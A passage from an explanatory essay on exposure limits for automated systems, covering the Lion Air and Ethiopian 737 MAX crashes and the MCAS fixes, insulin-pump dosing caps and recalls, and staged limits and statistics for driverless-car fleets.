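Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate.

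Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructed the flight second by second. MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds when theflaps were first retracted. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, and retracted them about three minutes later. In the next six and a half minutes, MCAS activated another 26 times.

These 26 movements lasted about two minutes in total. At 0.27 degrees a second, they add up to about 32 degrees, nearly twice the stabiliser's full range. The captain interrupted 21 of them and kept bringing the stabiliser back to around 5 units. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for and then read a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Neither pilot recognised the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which the remedy was to cut power to the trim motor.

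The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed nose-up for a total of about ten seconds, while MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds. Four MCAS activations moved the stabiliser from 5.4 units to 0.3 in 47 seconds. The force on the first officer's control column reached 93 pounds (42 kg). The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute before it crashed, killing everyone on board.

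### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes how the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one showed about 15, and how MCAS then activated four times.

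| Activation | Duration | Stabiliser position (units) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 | Captain pulled with about 90 pounds (41 kg) of force, then trimmed back to 2.3 |
| Second | 7 seconds | 2.3 to about 0.4 (estimated from the rate) | Captain interrupted it and trimmed back to 2.3, then the crew cut power to the trim motor |
| Third | No movement | 2.3 | The power was still off |
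| Fourth | 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 | Crew had restored the power and trimmed up briefly |

Cutting the power stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim and left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, much as blocking Knight Capital's orders would have left the firm with its unwanted shares. The pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried and said it was not working. By then the aircraft was above its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and the air pushes harder on the stabiliser at high speed.

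The crew held the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for two and a half minutes. Then they switched the power back on, and five seconds after they last used the trim switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The recordings end 23 seconds later, and nobody survived.

On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser less than six degrees in total, compared with more than 30 on Lion Air 610. A ten-degree cap on total movement would have stopped MCAS during the eighth of its 27 activations on the Lion Air flight, but would never have stopped it on the Ethiopian one. Degrees of movement were also a poor measure of danger. The Ethiopian captain had recovered from a stabiliser position of about 0.4 units early in the flight, but 1.0 was too low at the much higher speed near the end. In the earlier loss bound, s therefore has to cover the worst speed the aircraft might reach.

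### Where the investigators disagreed

KNKT concluded that Boeing's design of MCAS and the FAA's certification of it were inadequate, and that neither the flight manual nor pilot training had mentioned the system. It also cited a sensor miscalibration that maintenance staff had missed, and the lack of an alert to show that the two sensors disagreed. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces part of KNKT's list of nine factors. One is that the pilots did not manage the alerts, radio calls and repeated activations effectively. KNKT attributed this both to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in handling, checklist use and communication that their trainers had seen before. The Indonesian news agency Antara reported KNKT's chair as saying that the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent.

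Another factor was a gap in the aircraft's log. The day before the crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely, but they did not report cutting the power. They also did not report that the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had been active throughout the flight. The engineers and the next crew therefore knew less about the fault than they could have.

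The FAA concluded from that earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work it out and handle it using existing procedures. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure, told Boeing to address the software and let the MAX keep flying. The FAA had the authority to ground the whole fleet, but its review left a faulty system in service. Its evidence that pilots could handle the fault was thin, since one of the two crews that had faced it had just crashed.

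The Ethiopian investigators gave only one probable cause for their accident, MCAS acting on a false sensor reading. Flightradar24 reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart, the BEA, took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2023) said the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

The aircraft's speed shows why the crew's share of the blame is hard to settle. The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, which counts against the crew because a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But the false sensor reading had also stopped the flight computer from sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, and the pilots got no explicit alert about this. The dispute was about how much to blame factors other than MCAS. Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator quoted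 in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, had no doubt that MCAS played a major role.

### Comparing two sensors

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 emergency order and required airlines to install new software, among other changes.

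The new software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. This check would have caught both faults, since the readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one.

The comparison can miss errors. If a repair shop miscalibrated both sensors by the same amount, they would agree and both be wrong. The software also makes no comparison when it detects an electrical failure in one sensor. It ignores that sensor and runs MCAS on the other alone, as the original design did. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. It adds that if one occurred, the new limits would allow MCAS only one movement, of up to 2.5 degrees.

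### Limits that hold when the sensors are wrong

MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. A pilot can still interrupt it with the trim switch, and it may resume afterwards, but its total nose-down movement during that event cannot exceed 2.5 degrees. It can activate again only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. A sensor stuck on a high reading would therefore trigger MCAS only once.

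An angle-of-attack reading that swung up and down could still trigger MCAS repeatedly. The software normally moves the stabiliser back when the angle falls, so these movements should cancel out. In case they don't, it also compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and the aircraft records a fault for the maintenance crew.

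Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that MCAS needed very little change to become harmless even when it triggered by mistake, and calls the use of both sensors an additional safeguard. It also notes that pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so switching it off does little harm, unlike switching off an insulin pump.

Both limits can reset without a review, so neither is quite an exposure cap. The allowance for each event renews when the sensor reading falls. The starting point for the position limit resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. In principle, a fault that recurred every six minutes could start from a new position each time. But the pilots would have at least five minutes in between to retrim the aircraft, compared with five seconds in the original design.

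### How much a pilot can undo

Boeing and the FAA set the position limit so that, however often MCAS activates, the elevators have enough movement left for the crew to keep the aircraft level. The FAA's order, quoted in Aviation Today (2020), requires that pilots be able to control the pitch "by using only the control column", without electric or manual trim.

This asks much less of pilots than the FAA had asked in 2018. They no longer have to recognise a runaway stabiliser among several other alerts, remember two switches and use them in time. Under the FAA's new standard, safety must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing and the FAA also tested the changes in a simulator with airline pilots of different experience levels from the US and abroad.

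The limit still assumes that a pilot will pull the column back when the nose drops, and keep pulling for as long as necessary. That is a natural reaction, but a false high angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning to which pilots normally respond by lowering the nose. The stick shaker was active for most of both fatal flights, and the pilots still pulled back hard, so the assumption seems reasonable. The assumption is safest if a tired or frightened pilot can keep up the required force for several minutes.

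The manual trim wheel shows how such an estimate can go wrong. After the crashes, Boeing measured how hard pilots could turn the wheel. It showed that the wheel met the rules at speeds up to the maximum operating speed, but the Ethiopian crew had needed to use it at a higher speed.

The retailer with the refund software could size its cap in the same way. Suppose its staff can check and recall 100 refunds in the 24 hours that its bank allows. The £20,000 cap permits 500 average-sized refunds, so the staff could undo only a fifth of them. To be able to reverse everything, the retailer has to stop the software after 100 refunds, however small they are. It should also find out how many refunds the staff can recall when colleagues are away and customers are on the phone, because a fault may well come on a day like that.

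## Automated insulin delivery, where stopping is also dangerous

Boeing could let MCAS switch itself off for the rest of a flight because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without it, but an insulin pump cannot safely stop for long. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and can become seriously ill within hours if a pump stops supplying it. Too much insulin is also dangerous because it can lower glucose until the brain runs short of fuel. An automated pump therefore needs a limit on the extra insulin it gives and a safe way to continue after it reaches that limit.

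### How the loop works

In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm works out how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. The pump supplies a steady background flow of insulin at what is called the basal rate, measured in units per hour. Users add larger single doses, called boluses, when they eat. Some systems also give boluses automatically to bring down high glucose.

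Even "fast-acting" insulin takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect and several hours to wear off. If the algorithm ignored this delay, it would see the same high glucose every five minutes and keep giving more insulin for it. It therefore tracks insulin on board, which is insulin given but not yet used up. The reference design from OpenAPS, an open-source project whose software people with diabetes run with their own pumps and sensors, uses it to predict where glucose will settle:

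**eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin on board)**

Insulin sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. If the sensor shows 200 mg/dL, the sensitivity is 50 mg/dL per unit, and one unit is still active in the body, the algorithm predicts that glucose will fall to 150. Most people with diabetes aim to stay between 70 and 180.

OpenAPS measures insulin on board relative to the scheduled basal rate. Delivering 2 units in an hour when 1 was scheduled adds 1 unit, minus whatever has worn off, and pausing delivery can make the figure negative. Many pumps count only boluses. On one commercial pump, for example, the "active insulin" on the home screen is what remains from past boluses, according to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*. A cap based on a bolus-only figure would miss any extra insulin the algorithm delivered by raising the basal rate.

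### Commands that are safe to repeat

The first OpenAPS algorithm could not give boluses. Insulin pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often one can follow another, so software that kept repeating a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount. Any per-decision limit has this weakness, including the one in the original MCAS.

The algorithm instead set a temporary basal rate for 30 minutes at a time. If a bug sends a one-unit bolus command ten times, the person gets ten units. If it sends a command for 2 units an hour ten times in quick succession, the pump still runs at 2 units an hour and stops slightly later than it would have after one command. The command also expires by itself, so if the software crashes or loses contact, the pump finishes the 30 minutes and returns to its scheduled rate.

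A later version does give small boluses around mealtimes, to respond faster when glucose rises. Before each one, it sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back into range if the person absorbs no more of the meal. It then checks the pump's dosing history and reservoir level, and checks the reservoir again immediately before dosing. Each bolus is at most a third of the insulin the algorithm estimates the person needs, so if two controllers are running by mistake and both dose at once, the person gets at most two-thirds.

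The reservoir level is a useful second counter because it falls when insulin leaves, even if the software failed to log the dose. Knight Capital had no such check between its router and the exchanges.

### The ceiling on the basal rate

OpenAPS limits the temporary basal rate to the lowest of three figures: the maximum set on the pump, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. Suppose the pump's maximum is 4 units an hour, the highest scheduled rate is 1.2 and the current one is 1.0. The three figures are 4, 3.6 and 4, so the ceiling is 3.6. If the scheduled rate drops to 0.6 at night, the ceiling falls to 2.4.

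The pump setting adds protection against bad data. If a user types 12 instead of 1.2 as the highest rate, the second figure rises to 36, but the pump still ignores any command above 4. The pump enforces this limit itself, so the limit also holds if the algorithm miscalculates.

At 3.6 units an hour, the person in this example gets 2.6 units an hour more than scheduled. One excess unit builds up in about 23 minutes. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, that excess will eventually lower a reading of 120 to 70. Three excess units build up in about 70 minutes. The same calculation then gives −30, which is impossible, but without food or other treatment, the person's glucose could fall low enough to cause a seizure or coma.

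OpenAPS chose the ceiling so that a person could counteract the worst malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrates, which people with diabetes already do every day or two. If 10 grams of carbohydrate offset one unit of insulin, offsetting three excess units would take about 30 grams, or a large glass of juice. As with the elevators on the 737 MAX, this limit depends on a person being able to undo the error, but the pilots were awake, and a person with a pump may be asleep for eight hours. At 2.6 excess units an hour, that person would receive almost 21 excess units overnight.

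### A limit on insulin on board

OpenAPS therefore has a second limit, the maximum insulin on board. The algorithm may not raise the basal rate if that would take net insulin on board more than a set margin above the amount from the user's own boluses. The margin is zero by default, so the algorithm can reduce insulin when glucose is heading too low and replace what it withheld once glucose recovers, but it can't add insulin just because glucose is high. Users who want it to do that have to raise the margin themselves.

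The right margin depends on the person. In the earlier loss bound, s is the harm one unit of exposure can cause, which here is insulin sensitivity. One excess unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL in the adult above but might lower it by 200 in a small child, enough to be life-threatening. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*, the manual for a phone app that uses the OpenAPS algorithm, lists limits on the temporary basal rate that users can't exceed: 2 units an hour for a child, 5 for a teenager, 10 for an adult and 25 during pregnancy. These categories are broad, so a two-year-old and a ten-year-old have the same limit.

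Commercial systems have a similar problem. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* warns against using the company's algorithm for anyone who weighs less than 20 pounds (9 kg) or needs less than 5 units of insulin a day.

### Limits that release themselves

The maximum insulin on board is an outstanding-exposure limit, so the system can deliver more insulin without review as earlier doses wear off. This makes sense when a brief error caused the excess, but if the fault persists, the system can deliver too much again as soon as the limit allows.

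Suppose the margin is one unit, insulin wears off evenly over five hours, and the sensor is stuck on a high reading. The algorithm adds one excess unit in the first 25 minutes or so and then has to stop. An hour later about a fifth of that unit has worn off, and the algorithm replaces it. In the long run it gives about two excess units every five hours. Glucose falls below 70 mg/dL after about three and a half hours and keeps falling by around 20 mg/dL an hour, even though there is never more than one excess unit on board and a single unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL. The algorithm normally cuts off insulin when glucose is low, but here it doesn't because the sensor still reads high.

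A true exposure cap of one excess unit of insulin would stop the algorithm from adding more until someone checked. The largest fall in glucose would then be 50 mg/dL, however long the sensor stayed wrong.

Tandem's pumps, which are approved for sale in the United States, also use a limit that lifts automatically. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ Alerts on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump* describes a maximum for any two hours, for example half of the person's usual daily insulin, counting both basal insulin and boluses. If the pump stays at the maximum for 20 minutes, it suspends delivery for at least five minutes, shows an alert and resumes once the two-hour total has dropped. For someone who uses 40 units a day, the maximum would be 20 units. The maximum has to be large because a big meal can need ten units or more, but 20 unneeded units could be fatal. In principle, a fault could also deliver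 half a day's insulin every two hours, or six days' worth in a day.

Tandem has tighter limits on what the algorithm does by itself. The German Diabetes Society's *AGDT Fact Sheet AID* (2022) reports that the pump automatically gives 60% of the correction dose the algorithm calculates, up to 6 units, at most once an hour. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and a faulty sensor reads 190 mg/dL above target when the person's glucose is actually 120, the algorithm calculates a dose of 3.8 units and the pump gives about 2.3. That would still lower glucose by about 115 mg/dL, so the person depends on the sensor being right or on noticing the symptoms of low glucose and eating.

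### Asking the user for a blood test

Some systems come closer to a review. A comparison of five commercial systems by the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists (ADCES, 2026) describes how Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can leave full automation and deliver a fixed basal rate when it has been giving its maximum or minimum amount of insulin, or when the sensor may be unreliable. If the user doesn't enter a blood glucose reading in time, the pump leaves automation completely and needs a reading before it will return. Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* puts the limit at four hours of basal insulin not based on the sensor.

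A finger-prick test is a good review here because it takes a minute, the user can do it at home, and it doesn't rely on the sensor that may be at fault. A reading of 60 when the sensor shows 250 would expose the fault.

Insulet's Omnipod 5 requires less of the user. After a long period at maximum delivery, it prompts the user to check the sensor's accuracy and look for the cause of the high glucose, but stays in automated mode. After a long suspension of insulin, it switches to a fixed basal rate until the user clears the alarm. A tired user can clear an alarm without testing anything, much as the Citigroup trader clicked through 711 warnings.

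### What happens when insulin stops

Pumps use fast-acting insulin, so the body has little in reserve when delivery stops. Without insulin, it burns fat and produces acids called ketones, which can build up to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. In its 780G manual, Medtronic tells users who disconnect for more than an hour to ask a healthcare professional about another way to get insulin. Someone therefore has to review a stopped pump within hours, whereas an AI-drafted prescription for acne cream can wait until a doctor is free.

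A recall in autumn 2026 covered certain Tandem Mobi pumps that wrongly detected a blockage in the flow of insulin, suspended delivery and waited for the user to acknowledge the alarm and restart delivery. Newsroom America (2026), summarising a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. The blockage alarm isn't an exposure cap, but a cap that cut insulin to zero until a person responded would carry the same risk.

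Stopping insulin delivery is reasonable when the tube is blocked, because the insulin isn't reaching the person and pressure can build up behind the blockage. Stopping is harder to justify when the pump works and only the algorithm is in doubt.

Other faults have stopped pumps. MedTech Dive reported four serious injuries linked to software in the Mobi that wrongly detected a motor failure. The University of Washington's *Tandem insulin pump error prompts urgent correction* counts 59 injuries among 700 reports about a malfunction that halted delivery in the t:slim X2. These figures don't include the number of people using the pumps, so they can't show how often such faults cause harm or whether too little insulin is a bigger risk than too much. Strict limits on extra insulin may be one reason so many of the remaining injuries come from too little.

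### Falling back to a preset rate

A better response to a suspect algorithm is to stop it from changing the dose while the pump keeps delivering basal insulin. Tandem took this approach in February 2025, after finding that a version of its pump software could misread glucose trends following a gap in sensor data, which could lead to too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) records that the company told users to turn off the algorithm immediately but keep using the pump, which would deliver insulin at their programmed rates.

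In the US, the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) similarly requires pumps to maintain safe therapy when they lose contact with the software that controls them, and gives "reverting to a pre-programmed, safe drug delivery rate" as an example. It lists both giving too little of a drug and giving too much as risks.

The companion rule for the controlling software, the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), requires clinical data, tests of the risk controls, safe operation when incoming data are out of bounds, and a log of commands, malfunctions and alarms. It sets no maximum dose, so each manufacturer has to choose its own limits and show that the system is safe with them, much as US brokers choose their own thresholds under the market access rule. A single maximum would suit few patients because insulin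 sensitivity varies so much.

The five systems that ADCES compared respond differently when glucose readings stop.

| System | Insulin without sensor readings | How full automation returns |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Fixed basal rate from the algorithm, then programmed rates | User enters a blood glucose reading if time runs out |
| Omnipod 5 | Fixed basal rate after 20 minutes | Automatically when readings return |
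| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed basal rates after 20 minutes | Automatically when readings return |
| twiist | Programmed basal rates within 30 minutes, if readings are missing for more than 15 minutes | Automatically when readings return |
| iLet | Automated doses based on readings the user enters, for up to 72 hours, then none | When the sensor reconnects |

The iLet has no programmed basal rates to fall back on, because it calculates all its doses from the user's weight and past glucose. It stops delivering insulin after 72 hours without a sensor, and ADCES considers a backup plan vital. The pump displays the user's recent daily doses, which can help in calculating injection doses.

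A preset rate isn't always safe either. If the algorithm has already given three excess units, they will keep lowering glucose after the pump returns to its normal rate. Cutting the trim motor similarly left the Ethiopian aircraft's stabiliser where it was. The person needs food, and the pump should give no insulin until glucose recovers. OpenAPS sets the rate to zero when glucose is well below target and not rising, provided the sensor is working. The pump can safely give no insulin for a while, but it needs a way to restart without waiting for someone to wake up.

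Limiting how much insulin the system can withhold also helps. If the scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour and a faulty sensor shows low glucose for eight hours overnight, the algorithm could withhold 8 units. MiniMed's limit on time at minimum delivery and Omnipod's alarm for long suspensions guard against this.

### Insulin that never reached the body

A pump's record of how much insulin the person has received can also be wrong. In March 2026 Insulet began recalling Omnipod 5 pods, disposable pumps worn on the skin, because some had a torn internal tube that let insulin leak inside the pod. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) lists about 1.24 million pods. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) reports 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April.

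The leak made the software's insulin count too high. If a pod pumped out three units and two leaked, the software would record three units while the body had received one. A limit on insulin on board would then hold back insulin from someone who was already short of it. Checking the reservoir wouldn't reveal the leak, because the leaked insulin had already left it.

However, the limit on automated delivery could reveal the problem. If glucose stayed high despite more and more insulin, the system could reach its maximum and alert the user to check their blood glucose. The FDA notes that this alert responds to the high glucose and maximum delivery, and does not detect the leak. Like an exposure cap, it can work without identifying the cause. But not every faulty pod produced an alert, and the 476 injuries show that the outcome also depends heavily on how the user responds.

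### What the trials tested

Clinical trials show that automated delivery works well overall. The CREATE trial, published in 2022, randomly assigned 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes to an OpenAPS algorithm on an Android phone or to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, the 44 people using the algorithm had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 71.2% of the day, up from 61.2%, while the other 53 fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood glucose or ketoacidosis.

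Two larger questions followed, about pregnancy and type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Tandem Diabetes Care, which sells the system in both trials, summarised results that medical journals published in 2025:

- The 2IQP trial randomly assigned more than 300 adults with type 2 diabetes to Control-IQ+ or their existing insulin treatment. A1C, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the algorithm and 0.3 without it. Nobody had ketoacidosis.
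- The CIRCUIT trial compared Control-IQ with standard treatment in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. Those with the algorithm spent 12.6 percentage points more of the day in the narrower target range for pregnancy, or about three hours. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology*, a summary of the FDA clearance, gives 91 participants at 14 sites.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life*, surveyed 62 Brazilians who used AndroidAPS and found that they spent an average of 78.5% of their time in range. People who build their own system may be unusually careful with their diabetes, so this result can't be attributed entirely to the software.

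All these results come from comparing people who had automated dosing, including its limits, with people who didn't. They don't show whether a maximum of one unit on board is safer than three, or how often the limits took effect. To find out which limit is safer, researchers would have to give everyone the same algorithm and vary only the limit.

Even that trial would probably be too small to show what a cap does in a rare malfunction. In CREATE, 44 people used the algorithm for about 20 person-years in total. Even with no severe events in that time, the true rate could be as high as one for every seven years of use, at the usual 95% confidence level. A manufacturer can test the limits more directly by feeding false sensor readings to a pump that isn't connected to anyone and measuring how much insulin it delivers before stopping.

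## Driverless cars and AI prescribing under staged limits

The insulin trial with 44 users was too small to show how often the algorithm might seriously harm someone. Regulators of driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. They want to keep fleets small until the cars are shown to be safe, but showing this with a small fleet can take decades. US authorities have tried limiting the number of vehicles and the roads they may use. For a medical AI in Utah, they have based the level of supervision on the number of patients it has treated.

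### The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles

US car safety standards assume a human driver, so they require equipment such as mirrors and a brake pedal. A manufacturer that wants to leave these out needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Section 30113 in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 49* limits this kind of exemption to 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months.

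This is a rate limit, because a new allowance begins each year, but exemptions also expire. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Amazon's Zoox the first exemption for paid robotaxis without human controls. The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years. The exemption ends on 31 July 2028, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox can therefore add up to 5,000 vehicles before NHTSA has to decide whether to renew the exemption, so the two limits together work somewhat like an exposure cap. NHTSA can also change the conditions or withdraw the exemption sooner. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it received the exemption, so the vehicle limit is unlikely to restrict it soon.

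The federal cap covers only vehicles that depart from the standards, including Zoox's 105. It doesn't apply to Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, because Waymo fits its technology to ordinary cars with steering wheels and needs no exemption. Waymo has thousands of vehicles. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026.

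A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would raise the limit to 90,000 and require manufacturers to certify a "safety case", a structured argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. A House subcommittee passed the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) reported on 1 May that the full committee had not yet scheduled its session on the bill. An earlier bill of the same name would have raised the limit in yearly steps to 100,000. The House passed it in 2017, but the Senate did not.

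NHTSA has made exemptions easier to get. Levin reports in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that the agency is simplifying applications and now lets vehicles built before an exemption was granted qualify for it.

### California's permits

California makes a company go through three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under rules released in April 2026, ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000.

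A deployment permit covers certain roads, areas, hours, speeds and vehicle models. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a company to apply again before it significantly extends any of these, and most companies must first drive another 25,000 test miles. The list of changes that need approval does not include the number of cars, so a company with a permit for 100 cars could put 1,000 of the same model on the same roads without applying again.

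If the department later finds a problem, it can reduce the number of cars on the road each day, the area they cover or their hours, and it can do so immediately if it sees an imminent hazard. Before the department lifts a restriction, the company must submit data that convince it the problem is resolved. That is a proper review, but the department orders it only after something has gone wrong.

### Cruise in 2023

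In August 2023, California let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise had intended pulling over as a safe response to a minor collision, but like stopping an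 insulin pump, it can be dangerous in the wrong circumstances.

The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. According to the California State Assembly, the company lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. The department said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. A reviewer who depends on the operator for evidence can therefore miss a serious fault.

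The smaller fleet did make such an accident less likely. If the full fleet averaged 0.2 accidents of this severity a year, it would have about an 18% chance of at least one in a year. Halving the fleet would cut the average to 0.1 and the chance to about 10%. Likewise, accidents increase as a fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile was falling.

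But halving the fleet did not reduce the injuries in the accident, because one car was enough to cause them. A single car can kill several people. If exposure in the earlier loss bound is the number of vehicles, s has to be the most harm one vehicle can cause. The retailer with the refund software could keep s low by limiting each refund to £200. A fleet cap does not limit the harm each car can cause, so a regulator that wants to limit severity has to restrict what each car does.

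### Keeping Waymo off the freeways

A regulator can restrict speed, among other things. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways but let the company keep driving on other streets. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, where nobody was hurt. The next day, another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too.

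Waymo had paused its freeway service in May after trouble with construction zones, and updated its software before resuming. CBS News reports that the November incidents came after those corrections and despite a previous restriction. This matches the case in the earlier arithmetic where a system passes review with the fault still in it. The three cars on Route 101 ran the same software and made the same mistake, like the F-22s in Scharre's example.

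Waymo's overall record is good, but a driverless car with a low average accident rate can still be dangerous on one kind of road. The amount of driving needed to establish even the average rate can be calculated.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has an unknown probability q on each trial, and n independent trials pass without one. The chance of that is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the largest q that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

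**(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q. So:

**q ≈ 3/n**

If an event hasn't occurred in n trials, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper bound on its probability, at 95% confidence. After 50,000 miles without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as 60 crashes per million miles. Police in the US record about two per million miles of ordinary driving, so meeting California's mileage requirement can't by itself show that a car crashes less often than human drivers do.

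Deaths are far rarer than crashes. In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used a US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. They calculated that this would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

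The table gives the same calculation for three fleets, assuming that each robotaxi drives 150 miles a day.

| Fleet | Miles a year | Time to drive 275 million miles | Deaths a year at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 (Zoox in July 2026) | 5.7 million | 48 years | 0.06 |
| 2,500 (one year's exemption limit) | 137 million | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 90,000 (limit in the SELF DRIVE Act) | 4.9 billion | 3 weeks | 54 |

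Cars twice as deadly as human drivers would kill about six people in 275 million miles, regardless of fleet size. A limit on the number of vehicles would therefore spread those deaths over a longer period, giving investigators time to study each one and stop the fleet, but it wouldn't reduce the number of deaths it takes to discover that the cars are dangerous. With 90,000 cars, all six deaths could occur before anyone had finished investigating the first. A cap on the fleet's total miles, with a review each time the fleet reached it, would limit the exposure more directly.

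### What Waymo's miles can show

The California State Assembly puts Waymo's driving since 2023 at 61.5 million miles. If nobody had died, the upper bound would be about 4.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counting that death changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and raises the upper bound to 7.7. Data on deaths over that mileage can't rule out a rate that high, but they don't show that Waymo's cars are that dangerous.

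It's hard to blame a stationary car for that death. But the human rate also includes many deaths in which one driver did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to include such deaths in both rates or exclude them from both.

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles across all cities by September 2025, and its larger fleet has probably taken the total past 275 million since. That would have been enough to show that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than human drivers' if there had been no deaths, but with one death Waymo needs about 435 million miles, and every further death adds more. The company also keeps changing its software, so its early miles are weaker evidence about the cars on the road now.

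### Milder crashes and simulated ones

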